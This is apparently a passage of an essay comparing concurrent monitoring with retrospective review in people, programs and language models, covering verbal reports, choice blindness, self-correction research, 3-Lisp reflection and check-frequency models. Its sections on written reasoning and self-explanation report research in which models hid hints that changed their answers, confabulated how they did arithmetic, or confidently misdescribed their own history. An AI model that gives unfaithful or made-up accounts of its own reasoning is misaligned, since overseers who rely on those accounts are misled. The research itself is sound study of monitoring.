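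Zou and colleagues also replaced one of the ten tokens with the word for the concept, without injecting anything, and models rarely located that word. So the models weren't just reporting any odd word in the text. This partly answers Singh and colleagues, although a single odd word influences a model much less than a page of sentences about an obsession.

The rest of the disagreement is about what to call introspection. For Zou and colleagues, detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report is accurate, depends on the internal change through a route inside the model, and doesn't just put the injected concept into words. Singh and colleagues also want evidence that something in the model represents the state as the model's own. They wouldn't call it introspection if a rule produced the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever some activations got too large, even if the rule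 were perfectly reliable.

Such a rule would still be a form of monitoring, as a smoke alarm is, and could give a warning in time to act on it. Its usefulness for that purpose would depend more on how often its warnings are correct and how many kinds of fault it covers. Concept injection provides little evidence about the range of faults covered, because a planted concept is unlike most of the mistakes a model makes. For example, a model that can report a planted concept such as bread may still miss an error in its arithmetic.

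### Whether reporting makes the task harder

These experiments leave open whether a model does a task worse when it also has to report on itself. In the ten-token task, the model's only task was to report. Ferrara asked about the change either before the model answered the test question or afterward. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models could repeat a sentence exactly with a concept injected over it, and could also name the concept, but in separate runs.

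When people do two tasks at once, the second is often delayed because it has to wait for a central stage of processing. A transformer that monitors itself silently can't take longer over a token, since each pass has a fixed number of layers. If monitoring competes with the task for those layers, the result should be more mistakes.

Writing a report takes time and can disrupt the task. Once a model has written "I may have skipped a row", that sentence is part of the input to every later pass, whether or not it is true. The model might go back and catch a real error, or it might change a correct total.

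A direct test could give a model the same long sums under three sets of instructions. The model would only add in the first condition, also report on its own processing after every row in the second, and write unrelated text of the same length instead of the report in the third. The third condition is necessary because writing extra text gives a model extra passes, which could help or harm its adding whatever the text is about. To test silent monitoring, researchers could tell the model before some of the sums that they will ask about its processing at the end, and check whether the warning alone leads to more mistakes.

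## What a stored record can and cannot replace

If a language model finishes a sum before it learns that someone wants to know how it added, the question can't have caused any mistakes in the sum. The same is true of a person. Once the woman has written down the total of her column, checking it can't slow down or change her adding, and she can give the check her full attention. She can go over one row three times, and she can use facts she didn't have while she was adding, such as that her total is 90 more than the one on the receipt. Mill and Minsky both thought that minds study themselves mainly by looking back like this.

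But she needs something to look back at. A record can do the work of concurrent monitoring only if:

1. the agent can write it during the action without losing too much speed or accuracy,
2. it contains what the reviewer needs,
3. the reviewer reads it correctly, and
4. the review comes early enough to make a difference.

### What it costs to write a record

Retrospective review doesn't avoid interference altogether, because the agent writes the record while it acts. But recording often takes much less computation than judging. If the packing robot stores its grip force 100 times a second, using four bytes each time, it produces about 11.5 megabytes over an eight-hour shift, and checking the readings for abnormal values can wait until the evening. The harder problem is that an engineer has to decide in advance what to store. If the robot records its grip force but not the dampness of the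 cardboard, analysis in the evening won't show that it drops damp boxes more often.

Human memory is slower. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives a simple model of how people report their thoughts. In this model, short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps four, and it takes about 8 to 10 seconds to put together a new item and store it in long-term memory. If the woman takes 0.6 seconds to add each number, she gets through at least 13 numbers in that time. She will forget most of her running totals unless she stops to memorise them or writes them in the margin.

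A language model seems to keep a record without extra work, since the text it writes is also a record of what it has written. But it can process only a limited amount of text at once. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) puts this limit at 200,000 tokens for most current models and perhaps a million for the most advanced. An academic paper is about 10,000 tokens long, so a model reviewing thirty papers needs about 300,000 tokens before it has written a word. A model that works long enough will have to lose or shorten part of its record.

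### What gets into the record

How much a person can report depends on when someone asks her. In Ericsson and Simon's model, someone who speaks while she is working says what is in her short-term memory. If she reports just after a short task, some of that information is still in short-term memory and helps her retrieve the rest. Later, she has to search long-term memory, where similar episodes are easy to confuse, so after fifty similar sums she may describe a step from a different sum.

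Some steps in a task never enter short-term memory, so a person can't report them, even while doing the task. Ericsson and Simon give the example of adding 3 and 4. An adult is aware of the two numbers, the instruction to add and the answer, but nothing in between. If she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, she also has to keep track of intermediate results, such as 7 times 45 = 315, and can report them. With practice, more of the steps run without passing through short-term memory, so she can report fewer of them.

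The wording of the question matters too. If a researcher asks someone whether she broke a problem into parts, she can say yes without remembering it. Her answer is better evidence if she describes, unprompted, an intermediate result she was trying to reach. Questions about how she did the tasks in general are riskier still, because she may describe how she thinks people should do them.

*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who reported their thinking while making a decision made more separate statements, and revealed more about the steps leading to it, than people who reported afterwards. This suggests that some steps are hard to recover by the time a person has finished, though reports with more statements aren't necessarily more accurate.

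Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record made during the work. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this record leaves out. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

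Those hints were easy to use, though. Later in 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar test with hints that a model could use only by working something out, and the written reasoning almost always showed the model working it out. This fits Ericsson and Simon's distinction between the two sums. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything, as an adult can add 3 and 4, but a complicated hint takes several written steps, as 17 times 45 does. Written reasoning is therefore a better record of work that the model can't do without writing. If future models can do more in a single forward pass, their written reasoning may leave out more.

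### Explanations that don't come from the record

A person can remember accurately what happened and still explain it wrongly. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

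In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. One pair was "ocean" and "moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never said that the pairs had influenced their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, for example, or that their mother used it.

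Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for them to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third said his hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a different hint, which Maier had found to be useless, and all of them credited that one.

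Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what causes what, without consulting any memory of how they came to act. When these ideas are right, the explanation is too, but an outsider could have given the same one.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Participants might have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly, and some may have been right that another factor mattered more. Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions seconds or minutes afterwards, and they say they did not test what people could report if interrupted during the process.

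Ericsson and Simon thought people gave inaccurate reports like these when they were asked about information they had never attended to and had to guess. If so, the results give us little reason to distrust someone who reports getting 315 on the way to 765, though they show that a guess can sound as natural as a memory.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found a similar case when they traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum's rough size, another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens.

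The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding. The conversation contained only the question and the answer, which fit both the method it described and the one it used, so rereading it couldn't have corrected the explanation. The tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model and may miss part of the computation. Models can sometimes use stored internal values to report on themselves, so this one example doesn't show that they could never explain their arithmetic correctly.

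### Filling gaps with a self-model

Guessing can also make a record more useful. *Remembering what you did* (Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar, 2026) argues that people reconstruct their past actions by combining memory with a self-model. In the paper's example, someone looking for her keys vaguely remembers seeing them in the bedroom, but knows she seldom leaves them there.

Suppose her self-model gives the kitchen a probability of 50 per cent, the office 25, the entrance 20 and the bedroom 5. Suppose also that her vague memory is four times as likely if the keys are in the bedroom as if they are anywhere else. She multiplies the bedroom's 5 by 4 to get 20, while the other places still add up to 95. The bedroom's probability is now 20/115, or about 17 per cent, and the kitchen's is 50/115, or about 43 per cent, so she should look in the kitchen first. If her memory were clear enough to be 100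 times as likely with the keys in the bedroom, the bedroom's probability would be 500/595, or about 84 per cent.

In an example from Mazor and colleagues, a person finds her keys in her coat and learns that she sometimes leaves them there. They point out that an accurate self-model also reduces how much a person needs to remember, because she can work out what she would have done instead of storing every action. She can also use it to learn about the world. If she remembers cycling home through the city last Thursday, and she always takes the river path unless it is flooded, she can infer that the path was flooded.

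A self-model is least reliable when someone does something unusual, which is often when a review matters most. Suppose a man locks his front door on 99 mornings out of 100. If he relies on his self-model instead of memory, he will always say he locked it. He will be right 99 per cent of the time but will never discover the morning he forgot.

Mazor and colleagues describe more extreme cases in people with memory disorders. B.E., a shopkeeper, used to earn extra money by doing stocktakes for other shops. After an operation on a blood vessel in his brain, he repeatedly reported recent stocktakes that had never happened, often at shops where he had never worked. Patients with Alzheimer's disease tend to be more careful about such gaps. If someone asks whether they read the paper this morning, they may answer that they always read it in the morning. That answer is less specific, but it makes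 clear that they are describing a habit. An engineer could similarly have the robot mark each entry in its records as measured or inferred.

A flattering self-model causes further errors. People who divided money with a partner in experiments later overestimated how much they had given, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. In another study, people took an intelligence test and several months later tended to remember their answers as better than they were. Some recalled correctly answering questions they had never seen. Such errors can sustain themselves because people update their self-model using the memories it distorted.

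This proposal is based on existing studies, and there is still little direct evidence for it. Mazor and colleagues cite an analysis of 617 studies of memory for events, none of which tested how well people remember their own actions or decisions. Such memory is also hard to test, because someone who correctly says that she turned right in a maze may remember doing so, or may just know that she would turn right again.

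### When the record is false

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people notice when a record of their own choice is wrong, as most people assume they would. Each of the 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. Sometimes the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

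People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13 per cent. Even with unlimited time to choose and dissimilar faces, they noticed at once in at most 27 per cent. Later reports of having noticed something brought the total to at most 26 per cent of all swapped trials. People who have caught one swap are more likely to look for others, so Johansson and colleagues also calculated the rates without the trials that followed a person's first detection. These were 8.2 per cent at once and 20.4 per cent in total.

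The reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as confident, detailed and emotional as those they gave for real choices. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that must have come from the original choice, such as someone who said she had picked a woman for her smile while looking at a solemn face. People usually accepted the false record of what they had chosen, even though some memory of the real choice remained.

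Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

A better way of consulting memory may help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson’s findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces but helped people with one of their three swapped choices. For that choice, they handed over the photograph face down, and an interviewer guided the person back through the moment of choosing, asking what she had seen, heard and felt and steering her away from general explanations. People detected the swap 80 per cent of the time with this help, but did about as badly as in the original experiment without it.

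This shows that people can usually recall which face they chose if they do so before seeing the false record. It doesn't show that their accounts of why they chose it were correct. The interview might also have strengthened their memory of the face, so they might not have remembered it as well without the interview.

Others doubt that people miss the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues found that people's pupils widened on swapped trials, whether or not they reported anything. They conclude that people detect the swap but hesitate to mention it. That may be true of some participants, but a wider pupil shows only that something in the person registered a difference. Reluctance also can't be the whole explanation, since Vogel found in a Lund University thesis that people miss false feedback even when told to look for it.

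Persuasion can also change people's memory of what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their views on busing children to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, a student working for the experimenters argued the opposite view in a group discussion and persuaded many of the others. When asked what they had originally thought, students who had supported busing recalled, on average, having opposed it. They knew that the experimenters had their original answers and would check. The written record was useful here because the discussion couldn't change it.

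However, a written record is reliable only if it hasn't been rewritten. Waites describes a language-model agent whose software stored the conversation history and sent it back to the model with each new message. When the history grew too long, a separate program paused the agent, had another model summarise the history, replaced the history with the summary and resumed the agent. For a test, Waites set the length limit so low that a single message triggered this process.

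The agent could explain what a summary of its history was, but said nobody had written one yet. It also agreed that it had one in front of it and described the contents accurately. When Waites asked how the summary had got there, the agent said the system had provided it as a briefing at the start of the conversation.

Waites argues that the agent would have needed a memory from before the summary to recognise what had happened, and summarising had removed that memory. This seems right, and it means the agent's explanation was not absurd, since a briefing and a summary of its own past could have looked the same, but the agent was wrong to be certain. When Waites added a line with the number of times its history had been summarised, the agent answered correctly. This is a single demonstration, so we can't infer from it how often agents make this mistake or how often such a line would prevent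 it.

A summary can also drop something important. Waites imagines someone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. If the summary keeps only the sport, the chatbot may later offer betting tips. Repeated summarising makes such a loss more likely. If each summary has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a particular detail, the chance that the detail survives five of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Waites proposes marking important passages so that the software copies them word for word into each new summary. But the agent or the user has to recognise that a passage is important before a summary drops it.

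### Correcting an answer after writing it

Early attempts to have language models correct their own mistakes were encouraging. In *Reflexion* (2023), Noah Shinn and colleagues had an agent attempt a task, get a signal about whether it had succeeded, write a note about what had gone wrong, and read the note before trying again. On a standard set of programming problems, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 80 to 91 per cent. The agent wrote its own tests for these problems, but a computer ran them, so a failed test gave the agent information that it might not have got from rereading its program.

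*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues, reports how GPT-4 did on school mathematics problems without such help. It got 95.5 per cent right at first, 91.5 per cent after reviewing its answers once, and 89 per cent after reviewing them twice, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the other way round.

Huang and colleagues pointed out that some earlier studies had told models when their answers were wrong. This is a big advantage even for a model that learns nothing from its mistakes. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions that each have four choices. If someone tells it which 20 it got wrong, it can guess among the three remaining choices for each and get about seven more right.

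The 2023 title is now out of date as a general claim about language models. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason largely through rewards for correct final answers, and during this training it began to stop and re-examine earlier steps without being told to. Because the outside feedback came during training, the model no longer needed someone to point out each mistake.

It is less clear how much reviewing a finished answer contributes. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Liwei Kang and colleagues studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They found that what a model wrote after first reaching an answer mostly confirmed that answer and rarely changed it. A long review at the end is therefore weak evidence that the model would have caught an error. Checking may still be useful earlier, when a model can correct a step before it reaches any answer.

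Models may also overlook errors in their own text that they would catch elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui put the same errors either in a model's own answer or in a user's message. The fourteen models tested, most of them without special training in reasoning, often corrected the user's error but left their own. By Tsui's measure, this blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89 per cent. "Wait" contained no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to find it but needed a prompt to do so.

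Better feedback doesn't solve every problem either, because the agent still has to use it. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Dongwei Jiang and colleagues had models try again after receiving comments from another model that could see the correct solution. The models improved but fell short of the accuracy they should have reached if they had used the comments fully. Outside feedback is most useful when it adds something missing from the record, as the computer's test results did for Shinn's agent and the line about summaries did for Waites's in 2026.

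### Reviews that come too late

An agent can't undo some actions, even with a perfect review of a perfect record. If the robot packs a vase in a box that is too big, it can repack the vase at any time before the van leaves, but if it drops the vase, reading its records will only help it with the next one. Similarly, someone who sends an angry email can apologise, but the recipient will still have read it.

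More frequent reviews limit the damage, although no review after the action can save the first vase. At 600 boxes an hour, the robot packs 4,800 in an eight-hour shift. If its gripper becomes faulty halfway through and nobody looks at the records until the end, it will pack 2,400 boxes with the fault. With hourly reviews, it will pack at most 600.

An agent can sometimes review its reasoning before it acts. The robot can choose a box, check how it made the choice, and only then start packing. This check comes after the reasoning but early enough to affect the packing. It can't detect a slip during the lift, so for irreversible actions the agent also needs some way to monitor what it is doing as it does it.

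Waiting also has advantages. The robot can learn little from a single slip, but from a week's records it might learn that most of its slips involved damp cardboard. The table compares monitoring during an action with a review immediately afterwards and one much later.

| | Concurrent monitoring | Immediate review | Late review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interference** | Can compete with the action or change how the agent performs it | Leaves the finished action alone, but the agent had to store a record and may perform the next action differently | Same as immediate review, with a higher storage cost if the record has to last |
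| **Completeness** | Covers what the monitor can register at the time, which often excludes practised steps | Covers much of what the agent attended to, if the action was short | Covers only what the agent stored and has not lost, but can include the outcome and patterns across many actions |
| **Accuracy** | Little time to forget, but a busy agent may misjudge how it is doing | Fairly good for specific steps, poor for causes the agent never noticed | Poor if the agent fills gaps by guessing; better with an unaltered log and outside evidence |
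| **Power to change the act** | Can correct the action if it lasts long enough | Can undo or repair the action if it is reversible | Can usually change only later actions |

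## How artificial agents can divide their time between acting and reflecting

The designer of an agent can decide when the agent reflects. The packing robot could stop work to examine its reasoning, examine a little of it at every step, or keep working while a second program examines it. Researchers have proposed designs of all three kinds, mostly for reasoning programs rather than robots that handle objects.

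### Stopping to reflect

A computer often runs a program through an interpreter, a second program that carries out the first one's instructions. The interpreter keeps track of what each variable stands for and what remains to be done, but the program it runs usually can't access this information. Brian Cantwell Smith's *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982) describes 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp that gives programs this access.

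A 3-Lisp program reflects by calling a special kind of procedure. As des Rivières (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, explains, the procedure receives:

1. the material in the call, exactly as the programmer wrote it,
2. the environment, which gives the current value of each variable, and
3. the continuation, which represents everything the program would have done next with the result.

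The program waits while the procedure runs. The procedure can read these descriptions, change them and let the program continue from the changed state, or abandon the program. Des Rivières gives the example of a procedure called QUIT. If someone asks the computer to add 2 to the result of QUIT, the continuation amounts to "add this to 2 and display the answer". QUIT ignores the continuation and returns the word DONE, so the addition never happens. A debugging procedure might instead correct a variable's value and let the addition go ahead.

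Smith thought that no computational process could think about the fact that it is thinking about itself at that very instant. It has to step back and examine a description of its state "just a moment earlier". Minsky said much the same about minds. In 3-Lisp, the delay does no harm because the program waits after calling the procedure, so its state is still the same when the procedure reads the description.

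Smith also required reflection to have consequences. He imagines capsizing a canoe and working out that he should have leaned downstream. This would be worthless if he paddled the same way next time, and he couldn't have worked it out if he had forgotten what he was doing before he capsized. So reflection has to receive information about the action and be able to affect action in turn. Nelson and Narens called these two processes monitoring and control, and a program that merely contains its own text has neither.

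The world can keep changing while a program is suspended. A robot's program for choosing a box can stop to examine itself without harm, because the goods stay on the bench. But if the program that steadies the arm stops in the middle of a lift, a slipping vase will keep slipping.

### A tower of interpreters

A reflective procedure is also a program, so someone may want to examine it too. Smith solved this by writing the interpreter in 3-Lisp. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, a second copy of the interpreter at level 2 runs the first, and so on without end. When the user's program calls a reflective procedure, the procedure runs at level 1. If that procedure calls another, the new one runs at level 2 and receives the state of level 1. Each level can examine the one below it but not itself, as we would expect from Ryle's argument about comments.

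No machine can run infinitely many interpreters, but almost all of them would be doing the same thing. Above a certain level, each interpreter is only running another copy of the interpreter. Des Rivières calls these levels boring, and the machine can leave them out because their behaviour is already known. It runs an ordinary program directly, without any of the tower. When the program calls a reflective procedure, the machine does the following:

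1. It works out what state the interpreter at level 1 would be in if it had been running all along.
2. It passes the relevant parts of that state to the procedure.
3. It runs the procedure as part of level 1.
4. Once level 1 has nothing unusual left to do, it goes back to running level 0 directly.

The last step matters because an interpreter can make a program run many times more slowly. If each interpreter slows the program tenfold, a program with two interpreters above it takes 100 times as long. The machine therefore slows down mainly when it is reflecting.

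Des Rivières also considers a cruder method, restarting the whole computation with one more interpreter in between. Normally this would repeat everything the program had done to the outside world. Des Rivières and Smith point out in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, a joint draft of the paper, that if the machine has recorded its exchanges with the outside world, it can replay them instead.

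*The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes the tower without relying on reflection. This avoids the circularity that 3-Lisp may seem to have because it defines itself in terms of 3-Lisp.

According to Smith, we can think of 3-Lisp either as one process that moves between levels or as infinitely many processes that all run at once, because it behaves the same way in both cases. On either description, the program at level 0 makes no progress while a procedure at level 1 examines it, so in practice the program stops acting while it reflects.

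### Looking one step back

An agent can also reflect without stopping if its reasoning includes conclusions about what it has just been thinking. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed a logic for this in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990), and Perlis's group later called such systems active logics.

Standard logic describes what follows from a set of beliefs, however long it takes to work that out. In active logic, an agent reasons in numbered steps and derives its beliefs at each step from those at the step before. If the robot believes at step 1 that an order includes a vase and that vases need the large box, it concludes at step 2 that the order needs the large box. It also has a belief about which step it is on, which it updates at each step.

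An agent using active logic can refer to its earlier steps. The AI researcher Robert Moore pointed out that someone who is asked whether he has an older brother can answer "no" because he would know if he had one. The agent can reach the same answer by checking that it didn't believe it had a brother at the previous step. It can also deal with contradictions. If it believed at step 7 both that the large box was in stock and that it wasn't, it can note the conflict at step 8 and stop relying on either belief until it finds out more. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a reasoner that drew all the consequences would believe everything.

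Knowing how many steps have passed helps an agent handle deadlines. Perlis's group used the example of Dudley, who has to rescue Nell from a railway track before a train arrives. A perfect plan is useless if Dudley finishes making it after the train has passed, so he has to account for his planning time in the plan.

An agent that can reflect on step 7 while it works on the task in step 8 comes close to concurrent monitoring. But each conclusion about its own reasoning takes some computing. If a processor can draw 50 conclusions per step and ten of them are about earlier steps, only 40 are left for the task. The step number is also a good clock only if every step takes about the same time. Steps will get longer if the agent keeps adding beliefs and draws every conclusion it can from them, unless it forgets some of them.

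### Sharing time with a search for improvements

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a more ambitious form of reflection. A Gödel machine starts with a two-part program. One part deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a packing robot. The other searches for a proof that some change to the program would increase the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The two parts run in turns, so the machine might spend 90 per cent of its time on packing and 10 per cent on the search.

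The machine changes its program when the search finds a proof that changing it now is better than leaving it as it is and searching for longer. The proof must account for the time each option uses. The change can affect any part of the program, including the search and how much time it gets. In a world where the best policy is to repeat one action as fast as possible, the machine might delete the search altogether.

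To prove things about its current state, Schmidhuber's machine has to read its own memory while running, and some of that memory may change during the reading. For example, a computer stores the address of the instruction it is carrying out, and reading that address takes several instructions, each of which changes it. The machine therefore checks whether reading a part of its memory would alter that part, and doesn't use the reading if it would. Otherwise it produces a statement about that part of its memory that includes the time. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine begins a reading at step 7,770,000 and gets the statement at step 7,775,555, because checking the memory and reading the clock take 5,555 steps.

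Kant's worry that observation alters what it observes therefore applies to some parts of this machine but not others. For the parts it can't read directly, the machine may still be able to analyse its program afterwards and work out what they contained.

A proof about what to do now could be out of date by the time it is complete, so the machine instead proves that a change would be beneficial at a particular later moment. It makes the change only if that moment hasn't passed when the proof is finished.

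The machine can use an improvement only if it can prove that it is one. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and the machine will miss many others because its time and memory are limited. It also needs axioms that accurately describe its hardware and whatever it is supposed to assume about the world. Such axioms would be hard to write for a robot whose gripper wears out in unexpected ways.

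The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes a program that writes software and can modify its own code. The program uses logs of its failed tasks to suggest a change, then tests the changed version on programming problems instead of proving that the change is an improvement. Over many rounds, its success rate on one set of problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Tests are much easier to run than proofs are to find, but they don't guarantee that a change will help with other tasks. The program reflects between tasks, so reflection doesn't slow it down while it is solving a problem.

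### Critics with narrow jobs

Minsky's B-brain would be a single monitor for everything the A-brain does, but he also suggested using many smaller monitors. Push Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) reviews Minsky's theory that a mind is made up of many simple processes, none intelligent by itself. Some of these processes, called "critics" and "censors", give warnings or suppress other processes. The most elaborate ones compare what a person does with fragments of self-images she acquired earlier in life.

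Singh, who was Minsky's student, turned some of these ideas into a working program in his 2005 doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE*. The program's critics are procedures that each recognise a particular kind of problem and use a library of stories about similar problems to suggest what to do. They are arranged in six layers. The lowest reacts to events, the next deliberates about what to do, and the layers above deal with problems in the program's own thinking. Singh demonstrates the program with two simulated robots that try to build a table together.

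In the packing robot, a low-level critic might tighten a slipping grip. A critic in the next layer might predict that a vase won't fit in the box. A critic in a higher layer might detect that the robot has chosen too small a box three times, and look for the step in the robot's reasoning that keeps going wrong. This critic needs a record of the earlier choices but not a complete model of the robot.

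Critics only find the problems they are designed or trained to recognise. For example, there may be no critic for damp cardboard if nobody has thought of it. Critics also compete for computing resources with each other and with the rest of the program unless they have separate hardware. A detailed example like the one in Singh's thesis can show that a design works, but not how much its critics slow it down or how often they help.

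### Whether a check is worth its cost

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), proposed a way to decide how much an agent should think before it acts. They treated each computation as an action that has costs and benefits. Its value is

(expected utility of acting after the computation) − (expected utility of acting now),

where the first term allows for the time the computation takes.

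Suppose the robot is about to use a small box but could measure the goods again first. Measuring takes time worth 1 cent. There is a 20 per cent chance that it will show that a larger box is better, which would save 8 cents. The value of measuring is 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 cents, so the robot should do it. If the van is about to leave and the delay would cost 3 cents instead of 1, the value is 0.2 × 8 − 3 = −1.4 cents, and the robot should pack without measuring again.

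If no larger boxes are left, measuring can't change what the robot does, so it only wastes time. Similarly, a monitoring signal, however accurate, helps with the current action only if some value of the signal would lead the agent to act differently. Otherwise, it may still be useful later if the agent learns from it.

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, and the agent could ask whether that one is worthwhile, and so on. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress by using quick estimates. For instance, an agent can consider one computation at a time and assume that it will act immediately afterwards. The resulting estimate can be wrong. If the robot would change boxes only after finding that a vase is both too long and too wide, neither measurement seems worthwhile by itself, even though the two together might be.

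Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein applied similar reasoning to checks on a running program in *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2001). An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever it is interrupted, and its answer tends to improve the longer it runs. For example, a program planning a van's route might find a poor route in a second and keep shortening it for ten minutes. A controller has to decide when to stop the program and send the van. Checking the current route's quality takes time, so the controller shouldn't do it constantly.

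At each check, the controller decides how long to let the algorithm run, and whether to stop it at the end of that period or check again. If the answer has quality q at time t, the best value it can expect is

V(q, t) = the largest, over all running times Δt, of

- Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × U(q′, t + Δt), if it then stops without checking, or
- Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × V(q′, t + Δt) − C, if it checks and decides again.

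Pr(q′ | q, Δt) is the probability that the quality goes from q to q′ in time Δt, which the controller estimates from earlier runs. U is how useful an answer of a given quality is at a given time, and C is the penalty for a check. The sums are over every possible quality q′. The controller finds the best schedule by starting from the latest possible stopping time and working backwards.

The controller may as well check all the time if checks use no time or computing power, but if they use a great deal, it should choose a running time in advance and never check. When checks use a moderate amount, they don't have to be evenly spaced. For example, the controller has no reason to check the route after five seconds if it would let the program continue whatever it found.

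### How often to check

A simple model shows how the cost of a check affects how often an agent should make one. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that:

- each check costs c and always finds and fixes any error,
- an error starts with probability p at each step, and
- each step taken with an undetected error costs d.

If the agent checks every k steps, checking costs c/k per step. An error is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts about k/2 steps before the agent finds it. Errors therefore cost about p × d × k/2 per step, as long as they are rare enough that there is seldom more than one between checks. The total cost per step is about

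c/k + pdk/2.

This is lowest when k = √(2c/(pd)), where the two parts are equal. If c is 2, p is 0.01 and d is 1, the agent should check every √400 = 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checks per step | Cost of errors per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.005 | about 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

An agent that checks its work at every step loses about ten times as much time as one that checks every 20 steps. But the exact interval doesn't matter much, since an agent that checks twice or half as often as it should loses only a quarter more time.

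Separate hardware can change how often an agent should check its work. Suppose a second processor reduces the loss per check from 2 to 0.005 because the robot no longer has to take time away from packing. The best interval is then √(0.01/0.01) = 1, so the robot should check at every step. This works only if the loss came from checking and packing competing for the same processor, not from checks disrupting the packing, for example by denting boxes. The loss should also include any mistakes a check introduces, as when a language model reviews a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one.

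Less reliable checks should be more frequent. If each check has only a 50 per cent chance of finding an error, an error lasts one extra interval on average, for a total of 1.5k steps. The best interval is then √(c/(1.5pd)), which is about 12 steps instead of 20.

Irreversible errors need a check that predicts and prevents them before the robot acts. Suppose each error also does damage worth 1,000 the moment it starts, like dropping a valuable vase. This adds an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 per step, whether the robot checks for past errors every step or every 20, because the vase is already broken by the time the robot finds the error. The best interval for checking for past errors is therefore still 20 steps. If a check just before each lift adds a loss of 2 and always prevents the drop, making it every time reduces the total loss by 8 per step. If only one lift in 50 involves a vase,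 the robot can make the check before those lifts alone, which adds an average loss of 0.04 per step.

In the model, errors come without warning, so the agent can do no better than check at regular intervals. If errors usually followed a signal that was easy to monitor, such as a change in the sound of the motor, the robot could wait for that signal and then make a full check. Smith describes a person who does something similar by resolving to calm down and think whenever he starts to behave badly. He doesn't have to watch himself constantly, but something has to register that he has started to behave badly.

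### Monitors that nothing depends on

Even a monitor that needs little computation may be useless if the agent doesn't use its output. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) found this in experiments on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Small simulated agents moved around a loop with five pieces of food and two predators. They gained a point for eating and lost five whenever a predator caught them.

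Xie gave some of the agents three self-monitoring modules. The first estimated how confident the agent was and how surprising its latest internal state was. The second, a self-model, predicted the agent's internal state five steps ahead. The third estimated how much was happening at that moment and used this to adjust how heavily the agent weighed later rewards. At first, the agent received the modules' outputs as additional information, which it could ignore.

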